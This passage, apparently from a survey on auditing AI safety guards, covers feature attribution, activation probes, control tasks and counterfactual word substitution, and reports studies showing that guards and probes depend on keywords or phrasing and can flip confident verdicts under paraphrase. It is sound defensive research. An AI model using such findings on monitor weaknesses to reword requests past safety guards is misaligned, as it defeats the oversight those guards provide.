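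The baseline causes the trouble, but complete methods need one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that gives every input the same score, say 3. No feature affects the score, so each should get an attribution of 0. Without a baseline, the attributions would have to add up to the score itself, which is impossible because they total 0 and the score is 3.

### What the theorem means for words

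Words are discrete, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that the same argument works for discrete features with more than a few possible values. Each position in a prompt can hold any of tens of thousands of words. An attribution that compares "kill" with an empty baseline is therefore not guaranteed to predict what would happen if "stop" replaced "kill".

Attributions are more reliable when the auditor only wants to know the effect of deleting a word and uses the word's absence as the baseline. The word is then either present or absent, so there are no intermediate values at which the guard's function could be changed to alter the attribution. If a guard's score were a sum of separate effects, one per word, the SHAP value of "kill" would equal the effect of deleting it. Real guards combine words, however, so the problem returns. For example, SHAP could not distinguish the toy guard from the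 guard that needs both keywords.

Plain gradients reliably predict the effect of a small enough change to a word's embedding, but this is of little use in auditing a text classifier, because there may be no other word that close to "kill".

The theorem is a worst-case result, which proves that misleading models exist but not that ordinary training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues say that structure from the data or the training process could still make attributions informative in practice. In the planted-keyword test, for example, integrated gradients ranked the single planted token first in the LSTM's Wikipedia comments almost every time, so they were informative about that network's most important word.

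Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think that failures are also common. They first consider a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. For an input of 1 and a suitable baseline, any complete and linear method gets the direction of the slope wrong for more than a quarter of these models.

They also ran experiments on small trained networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. They shifted one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and tested whether attributions predicted the direction or size of the change in the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all methods were close to chance on images.

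None of these experiments used text, and each image feature was a single pixel, which usually matters far less than a word like "kill". One could also fairly object that SHAP and integrated gradients were never meant to measure small local changes. Even so, a score near zero does not prove that a word makes no difference.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and order every pair of features. The paper includes a formal version of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. Suppose "kill" and "attack" almost always occur together in a guard's training data. One training run might produce a guard that relies mostly on "kill", and the next might produce one that relies mostly on "attack". Any fixed ranking of the two words is then wrong about one of the guards.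 This matters for describing all guards trained on a dataset, but an auditor of one finished guard only needs a ranking that is right about that guard.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether a feature affects the output, the user tries n random values of it within a distance δ of the actual value, and concludes that it does if the output changes. This never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

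$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here ε is the smallest change in the output that the user cares about and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92 percent. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs.

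The formula doesn't carry over directly to words, which have no natural distance or maximum slope, but the amount of computation follows a similar pattern. Replacing "kill" with 50 alternatives takes only 50 runs of the guard, while trying every combination of 50 alternatives at ten positions would take about 100 quadrillion. Attributions may still help the auditor choose which words to test, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few runs. The greater risk is that a method gives the important word a low score and the auditor never tests it, so it is sensible to test some low-scoring words as well.

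## Probing the guard's internal activations

Attribution methods score the words of a prompt. An auditor can test what a guard has computed from those words by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the guard's activations to find out what information they contain. A probe used as the guard itself may depend on keywords like any other guard, so it needs its own audit.

### How to train a probe

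Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a guard distinguishes killing a person from killing a process. The auditor collects a few hundred prompts of each kind, runs the guard on them, and saves the vector h that it computes at one layer for one token. The usual choice is the last token of the prompt, because in a model that reads from left to right only this token's vector can draw on the whole text. A linear probe then computes

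$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where w holds one learned weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the guard unchanged. Finally, the auditor measures the probe's accuracy on prompts that it hasn't seen.

A probe can pass the held-out test without detecting whether a prompt is about a process or a person. If every prompt about processes mentions "Python" and no prompt about people does, the probe can succeed by detecting "Python", and new prompts from the same collection won't reveal this because they follow the same pattern. Success at a layer near the verdict is also more informative than success at the first layer, where the word's own vector is still present.

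### Did the guard learn the property, or did the probe?

A powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network itself never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorizing each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

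| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally good at predicting real parts of speech, but the large one is nearly as good at predicting nonsense labels. Its 97.3 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer.

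This is useful for studying keyword dependence because the control task measures how well a probe can work from word identity alone. Some later versions of the task don't measure this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences, and on one task its control probes stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 percent while the real probes reached nearly 100. But even a probe that memorizes words well can't predict random labels for new texts, so this control is much easier to pass. For a safety probe, a closer equivalent of the original would be to label prompts by whether they contain any of a set of randomly chosen ordinary words. If the probe learned that rule as easily as it learned "harmful", it could be spotting words in both cases.

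*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. Activations identify the word, which is most of what a probe needs to look up its tag. The paper tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.5 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A property that takes a lot of data or a complicated probe to extract gets a longer code, even if the final accuracy is high.

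### Information that the guard may not use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that they have no reason to use. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences 78 to 83 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Probes of networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs scored 80 to 83 percent. The probes couldn't have done this by memorizing words, because their training and test sentences used different verbs.

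Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. In networks that started with random vectors, accuracy on tense was only 60 to 63 percent, which is still above chance. In artificial tasks, Ravichander and colleagues found that networks also encoded properties that were pure noise in the data.

Language-model guards inherit information from earlier training. A probe that detects "this prompt mentions violence" in Llama Guard's activations may be detecting information that Llama 2 already encoded before anyone trained it as a guard. An auditor can check this by running the same experiment on the original language model. If the probe does equally well there, safety training didn't add the information, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether the guard's verdict depends on it.

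*Amnesic Probing* (2020) addresses that question by removing a property from the activations and measuring how the network's behavior changes. If w is the probe's direction, the experimenter subtracts the part of each vector that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so the experimenter repeats the step until linear probes do no better than guessing. The experimenter then lets the network finish its computation. In experiments on BERT, the paper found that high probing accuracy did not mean that the network used the information for its main task, predicting words.

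However, *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that a probe for one property may also rely on features that merely correlate with it, in which case removing the probe's direction damages those features too. Suppose a guard has only two activations. The first is 1 if the prompt contains "kill", and the second is 1 if it asks for help with violence. The verdict score equals the second activation, so the guard ignores the word "kill". But if the two usually occur together in the probe's training data, a probe for "kill" might learn the direction (0.8, 0.6). A violent prompt containing "kill" has activations (1, 1), and removing the probe's direction changes them to (−0.12, 0.16). The verdict score falls from 1 to 0.16, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the guard depended on the word.

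An auditor can also wrongly conclude that the guard doesn't use a property. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the property is necessary. If the verdict stays the same, the guard may have used the same information from a direction that wasn't removed. Removal is still better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, but the auditor should at least check that a newly trained probe can't recover the property, that probes for other properties still work, and that removing random directions has less effect.

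### Probes as safeguards

Probes make attractive guards because they use activations the chatbot has already computed, so they add very little delay. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a classifier with 12.6 million weights on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It reached F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 percent on held-out parts of three safety datasets. They say these scores compare favorably with those of guards hundreds of times larger. Because the probe has six layers and isn't linear, its success can't support their conclusion that the chatbot already holds safety information in a linearly separable form. They also report no control task and no comparison with a classifier that sees only words, so we can't tell from the scores how much the probe relies on vocabulary.

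In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate one dataset of malicious prompts from one of benign prompts, using the last layer's vector for the last token. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was always above 98 percent.

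The probes performed much worse on other datasets. Those trained on harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, recognized between 0 and 7.5 percent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. Those trained with BeaverTails instead of ForbiddenQuestions recognized 10.5 to 30.5 percent. A probable reason for the worst results is that the harmful training prompts were questions and the harmless ones were mostly commands. HarmBench's harmful prompts are also mostly commands, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would label them harmless.

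#### What equal accuracy can't show

Wang and colleagues then trained Naive Bayes classifiers on the same data. These classify a prompt only by which words and short phrases it contains, treating each as independent evidence, as in the earlier calculation with "kill" and "Python process". Their accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was mostly above 95. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes may also rely on surface patterns.

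That doesn't follow from the accuracies alone. Suppose every harmful prompt in a test asks for help with a bomb and contains the word "bomb", and no harmless prompt contains it. A word counter and a perfect judge of intent would both score 100 percent. The result does show that the usual test is too easy to distinguish the two, so the probes' 98 percent accuracy is not evidence that they understand harm. Finding out what the probes depend on requires changing the prompts.

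#### Harmless content in a harmful frame

In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of malicious prompts with harmless ones and kept the grammar and length the same, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these rewritten prompts as harmless and flagged the rest. GPT-4o then rephrased the rewritten prompts without changing their harmless meaning. For prompts based on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the table shows how often the probes correctly classified them as harmless.

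| Chatbot whose activations the probe reads | Harmless content, original sentence frame | Harmless content, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.4% | 99.8% |

This is an intervention, unlike the comparison with Naive Bayes, so it shows that the probes depend on the form of a request. The content is harmless in both columns and only the phrasing differs. Most of the flags remain even though the rewritten prompt no longer contains "bomb", so the alarming word wasn't necessary for the verdict on these prompts. An auditor who looked only for trigger words would therefore have missed the probes' main fault.

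The size of the effect is less certain. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, and one example in its instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", so some of the test prompts must be rather strange. The test prompts also seem to include rewrites of prompts from the probes' training data, which would make false alarms more likely than on unrelated text. GPT-4o's phrasing may have made the paraphrased prompts look more like the harmless training examples, because an OpenAI model also wrote Alpaca's instructions.

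The experiment also leaves out a comparison. Wang and colleagues paraphrased harmless prompts but didn't report what happens to paraphrased harmful ones. If the probes stopped flagging those as well, form would explain nearly everything. If they kept flagging them, the probes must respond to content too, with the form adding to the score. (Other researchers have since reworded requests while keeping the intent fixed.)

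#### Trigger words

Finally, the researchers ran the probes on XSTest's safe questions, which include the one about the Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of them, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes also depend on trigger words. This is plausible, but the previous experiment gives a reason to doubt it. XSTest's prompts are mostly short questions, and a probe that associates questions with harm might flag them whatever words they contain. Also testing the probes on "How do I stop a Python process?", which has no trigger word, would have separated the two explanations.

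#### Is the problem inherent to probes?

Wang and colleagues repeated parts of their study with other types of probe, other layers and chatbots without safety training, and found similar failures. They conclude from the comparison of probe types that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". However, they trained all of these probes on datasets in which the harmful and harmless examples also differed in form. When two features predict the labels equally well, the training data don't determine which one the probe uses.

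The chatbots themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether prompts were harmful, the chatbots were right at least 96.5 percent of the time on four datasets. The researchers see this as proof that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes don't use that understanding. But they report these results only for the original prompts, which Naive Bayes could classify by counting words, and not for the rewritten prompts or XSTest.

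### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses a more demanding test than separate collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Each of its 450 pairs contains a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, with similar phrasing. For example, a request to deploy malware and a request to analyze it after an attack share much of the same vocabulary.

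The main probes came from five chat models. Each probe's direction was the average activation for 100 harmful AdvBench prompts minus the average for 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. Schwarz set the threshold so that the probe flagged about 95 percent of a second batch of AdvBench prompts, then applied that threshold unchanged to the pairs.

On ordinary test data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the main set of 70 pairs, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. They still flagged 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones. The probe on Llama flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

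Within a pair, however, the harmful request scored higher 83 to 93 percent of the time. This can happen when the topic affects the score much more than the intent does. Suppose a legitimate question about locks scores 2 and a harmful one scores 3, while the scores for a pair about malware are 5 and 6. Both pairs are in the right order, but no single threshold works for both. A threshold of 4 misses the harmful question about locks and blocks the legitimate one about malware. Even with new thresholds chosen using other pairs, the average error across harmful and legitimate requests was still 23 to 33 percent.

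Schwarz also trained three more flexible kinds of classifier on the same AdvBench and Alpaca activations. They blocked at most 21 percent of the legitimate requests but caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones.

Other results in the study make the outlook for probes less bleak than Wang and colleagues suggest:

- Classifiers that counted words or short strings of letters did even worse when moved from the ordinary data to the pairs. Their AUROC fell from at least 0.976 to between 0.535 and 0.567, which is close to chance. The activation probes must therefore have picked up something beyond these word statistics.
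- Probes trained on some of the pairs and tested on others had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995. When Schwarz applied them to two other sets of pairs, it was still 0.930 to 0.982. So the activations do contain information that separates the two kinds of request, and a probe can learn to use it if the training data demand it.
- The original probes wrongly flagged only 0 to 1.2 percent of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 40 to 80 percent in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

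The second result is weaker than it looks because word counters trained on the pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.95, which means the pairs still contain verbal clues to the correct label. An automated judge agreed with 94 percent of Schwarz's labels for individual requests but found the phrasing similar in only 72 percent of the pairs. A probe trained on such pairs may have learned better clues without learning to recognize intent.

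The XSTest result shows that probes don't always raise many false alarms on trigger words, but it doesn't show that Schwarz's probes responded to the questions' meaning. AdvBench's harmful prompts are mostly commands, so the probes may have let XSTest's prompts through partly because they were phrased as questions. The same probes blocked most of the legitimate requests in the pairs, so a developer who tested them only on XSTest would have overestimated how well they worked.

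### Removing the telltale words from the test

Another way to test whether a probe does more than spot words is to compare it with a word counter on texts that lack the most obvious words. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, did this with probes trained on one Qwen model and transferred to a smaller one by matching the two models' activations. The word counter used the frequencies of words and two-word phrases.

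They first removed every test example that contained any of the 50 words most useful to the word counter. In a second version of the test, they chose harmful and harmless examples with similar vocabulary. The table shows the AUROC for each version.

| Task and classifier | Standard test | Without the 50 words | Similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, word counter | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
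| Toxicity, probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaks, word counter | 0.982 | undefined | 0.828 |
| Jailbreaks, probe | 0.934 | undefined | 0.778 |

For toxicity, the probe did as well without the 50 words as with them, so it doesn't need them to recognize toxic text. The comparison with the word counter is a bit unfair, because Lee and Kondor removed the words the word counter relied on most, and the probe might rely on others. In the fairer test, which used similar vocabulary, the probe lost 10 points and the word counter lost 20. This suggests that the probe uses vocabulary but also has other information.

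Jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training, couldn't be scored this way. Every jailbreak in the test contained at least one of the 50 words, so removing the examples with those words left no positive examples. The word counter also beat the probe on both other tests. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a jailbreak detector does more than check for those 50 words.

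Removing examples with keywords tests whether a probe needs the usual words to detect toxic text. It doesn't test whether those words alone would make the probe flag harmless text, so a probe could score perfectly and still flag the question about the Python process.

Two related studies also found that probes outperform word counters on difficult data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes and a word counter on the same artificial conversations, and the word counter did significantly worse than the best probe on the evaluation datasets. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a request calls for and included 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes got 60 percent of these completely right, compared with 36 to 39 percent for three classifiers that used only the text. Misleading wording still hurt the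 probes badly, since they got 94 percent of ordinary requests right. That study didn't involve harm, so its results may not carry over to safety probes.

### Training a probe to need more evidence

Developers have tried to fix keyword dependence by changing how a probe combines its scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that monitor conversations about biological and chemical weapons token by token. Biologists and chemists use many of the same terms legitimately, and false alarms had persisted even after earlier researchers added a lot of harmless scientific text to the training data. The paper attributes the problem to the way earlier probes were trained, which let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result.

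Their probe gives each token a score z and averages the scores over every window of 16 consecutive tokens. In training, it then averages the eight highest windows:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad z_{\text{conversation}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{top } 8} \bar{z}_t$$

They also added a penalty for uneven window scores, which applies only to harmless conversations and discourages sudden jumps at a single term.

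The formula is meant to make several parts of the conversation support a verdict of "harmful", but it doesn't guarantee this because the windows overlap. Suppose every token scores −1 except "Ebola", which scores 47. Each of the 16 windows that contain "Ebola" averages 2, so the eight highest windows also average 2, and the probe gives an 88 percent probability of harm because of one word. The penalty makes such extreme scores less likely, but only to the extent that the harmless training conversations contain the word.

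The method improved detection. On biological conversations with Llama 3.1, it scored 82 percent on a version of AUROC that focuses on low false alarm rates, up from 65 percent with the earlier training method. A version of Llama fine-tuned as a classifier also scored about 82 percent.

The more relevant test for keyword dependence uses 448 harmless prompts containing terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens. He and colleagues had a language model place the terms in crossword clues, translation requests, questions about word origins and other innocent contexts, and kept only prompts that a second model rated as clearly innocent. The new probe's AUROC was 1.5 points higher than the earlier method's on Llama 3.1 and 2.7 points higher on Qwen3. But every probe did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary test, and one of the older probes did better than the new one. Most of the probes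 also flagged players' requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

The fine-tuned classifier's performance dropped by a similar amount on the 448 prompts. The classifier takes the conversation as text, as Llama Guard does, so replacing a probe with a full language-model guard would not have solved the problem by itself.

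## Replacing, adding and removing words

An auditor can replace a word and compare the guard's verdicts before and after. This test, called counterfactual substitution, avoids the damaged sentences that deletion, LIME and SHAP produce, and it works even if the guard returns only a label. The hard part is choosing edits that change nothing except the word of interest.

### Names of groups in toxicity classifiers

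Some early work on such tests concerned the names of social groups. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. Since roughly 10 percent of the comments were toxic, more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic.

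To measure the problem, the researchers wrote sentence templates and filled them with about 50 identity terms. One harmless template was "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, in which every term appeared in the same contexts. If the classifier makes more mistakes with one term than with another, the term itself must be responsible. They summed up the differences as

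$$\sum_{t} |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|$$

where FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly flags and FPR_t is the same share for sentences containing term t.

They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the overrepresented terms harmlessly. Toxic comments tend to be short, so they balanced the data separately for each range of comment lengths. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. The differences between each term's false alarm rate and the overall rate summed to 74.1 for the original classifier, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the balanced one. With about 50 terms, the sum for a single classifier couldn't exceed 50, so these figures are probably totals over the ten training runs of each version. If so, the average difference per term was about 15 percentage points before balancing and a little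 over 10 afterward.

The control shows that balancing the terms, and not just adding data, produced the improvement. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused at least part of the dependence, although much of the dependence remained.

### The counterfactual token fairness gap

Templates cover only the sentences that somebody thought of writing. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, swapped identity terms in real comments as well. Their classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. They defined the counterfactual token fairness gap of a text x as

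$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

where f is the classifier's score and Φ(x) is the set of texts made from x by substitution.

The same measure works for any keyword. Suppose a guard gives "How do I kill a Python process?" a score of 0.62. Replacing "kill" with "stop", "end" and "terminate" gives scores of 0.08, 0.07 and 0.11. The differences are 0.54, 0.55 and 0.51, so the gap, which is their average, is 0.53. If the threshold is 0.5, all three replacements also change the verdict from unsafe to safe.

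The gap and the flip rate can give different results. With a threshold of 0.5, a change in score from 0.48 to 0.52 flips the verdict although the gap is only 0.04, while a change from 0.55 to 0.95 doesn't flip it. The flip rate matters more to users, who only notice whether the system blocks them, but the gap can reveal a dependence that would matter if the operator moved the threshold.

A gap of zero doesn't mean the classifier is right. Garg and colleagues compared several ways of reducing the gap, including replacing every identity term with the same special token, adding copies of the training comments with the terms swapped, and penalizing differences in log-odds between a comment and its swapped version. The table shows the average gap on short harmless comments for the 35 terms used in training and 12 terms kept out of it.

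| Training | Gap, terms used in training | Gap, other terms | Score, "Some people are gay" | Score, "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| One token for all groups | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Swapped copies added | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Strongest penalty on differences | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The single token removes the gap, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier now flags both harmless sentences. An auditor therefore needs to check the verdicts as well as the gap. The penalty works much better on these sentences, but it reduces the gap for other terms only from 0.091 to 0.076. A developer who trains against a list of words can get an excellent result on that list while the classifier still overreacts to other words, so the auditor should test words that aren't on the developer's list.

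### When the correct label changes too

Some substitutions also change the correct label, and the classifier's output should then change too. For example, a milder word can turn a threat into an ordinary question.

Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric counterfactuals. Their example is replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay", where "gay" is used as an insult. They expected these cases to be more common among toxic comments, since a comment may be toxic because it attacks one particular group. For the ordinary classifier, the average gap was 0.241 on toxic comments and 0.140 on harmless ones, but some of the gap on toxic comments may be legitimate. They therefore focused on harmless comments, though they noted that these can be asymmetric too. For example, a harmless mention of "black power" could become toxic if "white" replaced "black".

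The equivalent for guards is to replace an alarming word in a harmless prompt with a milder one. The correct label is "safe" both before and after the change.

Ignoring asymmetric cases can harm a classifier. With the strongest penalty, Garg and colleagues' classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. None of the 20 comments that only the new classifier got right had one. Forcing the classifier to give equal scores to texts that deserve different ones may therefore explain only about a third of the losses.

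### Replacements that read naturally

The edited text should also be fluent, or the guard may react to the odd phrasing. Deleting words often makes the text less fluent. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a comment complaining that an article never mentions "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim". After deletion, the comment complains that the article never mentions "", "" or "".

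The researchers collected 200 harmless online comments about Islam and tried several ways of removing the references to Islam. Three of the researchers then judged the results. A good counterfactual had to be fluent, no longer refer to Islam, deserve the same label as the original, and keep a reasonably similar meaning.

Deletion produced a good counterfactual for only 33 percent of the comments, while using a word list to replace Islamic terms with Christian ones did so for 84.5 percent. The researchers also asked LaMDA, a Google language model, to rewrite each comment so that it wasn't about Muslims, and 62 percent of its chosen rewrites were good. On comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, the word list and LaMDA had similar success rates, between 35 and 51 percent. One difficulty is that a term such as "cisgender athletes" still brings up the topic that the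 edit was supposed to remove.

The choice of replacement affects the result, as the choice of baseline does for integrated gradients. Fryer and colleagues ran the good counterfactuals through Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier. Scores fell by an average of 0.08 with the word list, 0.15 with LaMDA and 0.17 with deletion. The researchers suggest that the classifier may react to any mention of religion, in which case replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would hide most of the effect. This is plausible, but each average covers only the comments for which that method worked, and the word may have had more influence in the comments for which deletion worked.

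An auditor of a safety classifier has to choose what to replace a word with. Replacing "kill" with "destroy" might barely change the score because the classifier responds to both words. It is safer to use several replacements, including some with no violent meaning, and to report the result for each before averaging.

A chatbot can produce varied replacements quickly, but it may change the style of the text, as GPT-4o may have done in Wang, Wei and colleagues' study of probes. People should therefore check at least a sample of the rewritten prompts, ideally without knowing how the guard classified them.

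### Neutral edits as a control

Changing any word may alter a verdict, especially when the score is close to the threshold. An auditor can measure this background effect by making neutral edits to the same prompts, such as changing "How do I" to "How can I". Suppose replacing the alarming word flips 6 percent of verdicts and a neutral edit flips 4 percent. The alarming word then accounts for only about 2 points:

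$$\text{adjusted flip rate} = \text{flip rate}_{\text{keyword edit}} - \text{flip rate}_{\text{neutral edit}}$$

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) made this kind of correction for guards that monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools. The flip rate for English paraphrases was at most 1.4 points higher than for a placebo edit. Most guards were no more likely to change their verdicts when the paraphrase differed more from the original.

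Such a low average can hide effects in particular directions. In the same study, polite and wordy phrasing lowered the false alarm rate of the guard Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points and raised that of the guard Qwen 3.5 9B by 3.0. An auditor should therefore count changes toward "unsafe" and toward "safe" separately.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports much less reassuring results for guards that check ordinary text. It sorted texts by the guard's confidence and measured how often a paraphrase changed the verdict.

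| Guard | Flip rate, confidently unsafe | Flip rate, ambiguous | Flip rate, confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

"Ambiguous" means a score between 0.25 and 0.75. Flips there are unsurprising, but when a guard confidently labels a text unsafe, rewording the text shouldn't flip the label half the time. Many of these rates are simple fractions such as 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6, so they may come from only a few texts. The rates also have no placebo rate subtracted. A paraphrase changes several things at once, including length, tone and how explicitly it states the request. According to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), guards can mistake these for harmfulness. The table is good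 evidence that these guards can be unstable, but it doesn't show that particular words cause the flips.

Rewording the policy can also affect the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. A Claude Haiku model labeled the behavior unsafe when the policy used the phrase "must not", but safe when it used "is prohibited from" instead. The paper suggests that the model had memorized policy templates that go with certain verdicts. One case can't establish that, and repeating the original test several times would help check whether the verdict was stable before the wording changed.

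The paper treats a flipped verdict as reasonable, rather than a failure, when the case is borderline and a stricter policy has replaced a lenient one. This is another reason to keep the policy fixed when testing words in the prompt.

### How many prompts an auditor needs

A few striking examples can prove that a guard sometimes depends on a word, but estimating how often this happens takes a larger sample. If the auditor picks prompts at random and the true flip rate is p, the number needed for a margin of error m at 95 percent confidence is approximately

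$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The auditor doesn't know the flip rate p in advance, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample size n. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 prompts. If the flip rate turns out to be near 10 percent, 139 prompts would have been enough.

Measuring small effects takes many more prompts. Estimating a flip rate of about 5 percent to within 1 percentage point requires more than 1,800. Subtracting the flip rate for neutral edits adds uncertainty, because that rate is also an estimate.

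The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Filling seven templates with 55 words each also produces 385 prompts, but the guard may misclassify all 55 versions of a template for the same reason. The true margin of error could then be several times as large as the formula gives. The same applies to Dixon and colleagues' 77,000 sentences, which come from far fewer templates.

### Words that predict the label

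An auditor also has to decide which words to test. Tasawong and colleagues chose theirs from the guards' training data using local mutual information, which multiplies how often a word w and a label y occur together by the logarithm of p(y | w)/p(y).

Suppose half of the training prompts are harmful. "Write" appears in 10 percent of all prompts, and 80 percent of those are harmful, while "TNT" appears in 0.1 percent and all of those are harmful. With natural logarithms, the two scores are

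$$0.08 \times \log\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx 0.038, \qquad 0.001 \times \log\frac{1}{0.5} \approx 0.0007$$

"Write" scores about 54 times as high as "TNT", even though "TNT" is the better clue whenever it appears. In WildGuard's training data, the words associated with harm include "Write", "Generate" and "Create", and even "the" and "of". The experiments therefore mostly test dependence on ordinary words that are more common in harmful prompts, and reveal less about rarer, alarming words such as "kill".

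#### Bags of words

In the first experiment, Tasawong and colleagues took the 100 words most strongly associated with harm and strung together between 1 and 100 of them at random. One string began "controversial target from against". Since these strings contain no request, they counted every "harmful" verdict as a mistake. For comparison, they also made strings of random words from the model's vocabulary.

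WildGuard and Nvidia's guard, NemoGuard, both generally flagged more strings as the number of harm-associated words increased, but not as the number of random words increased.

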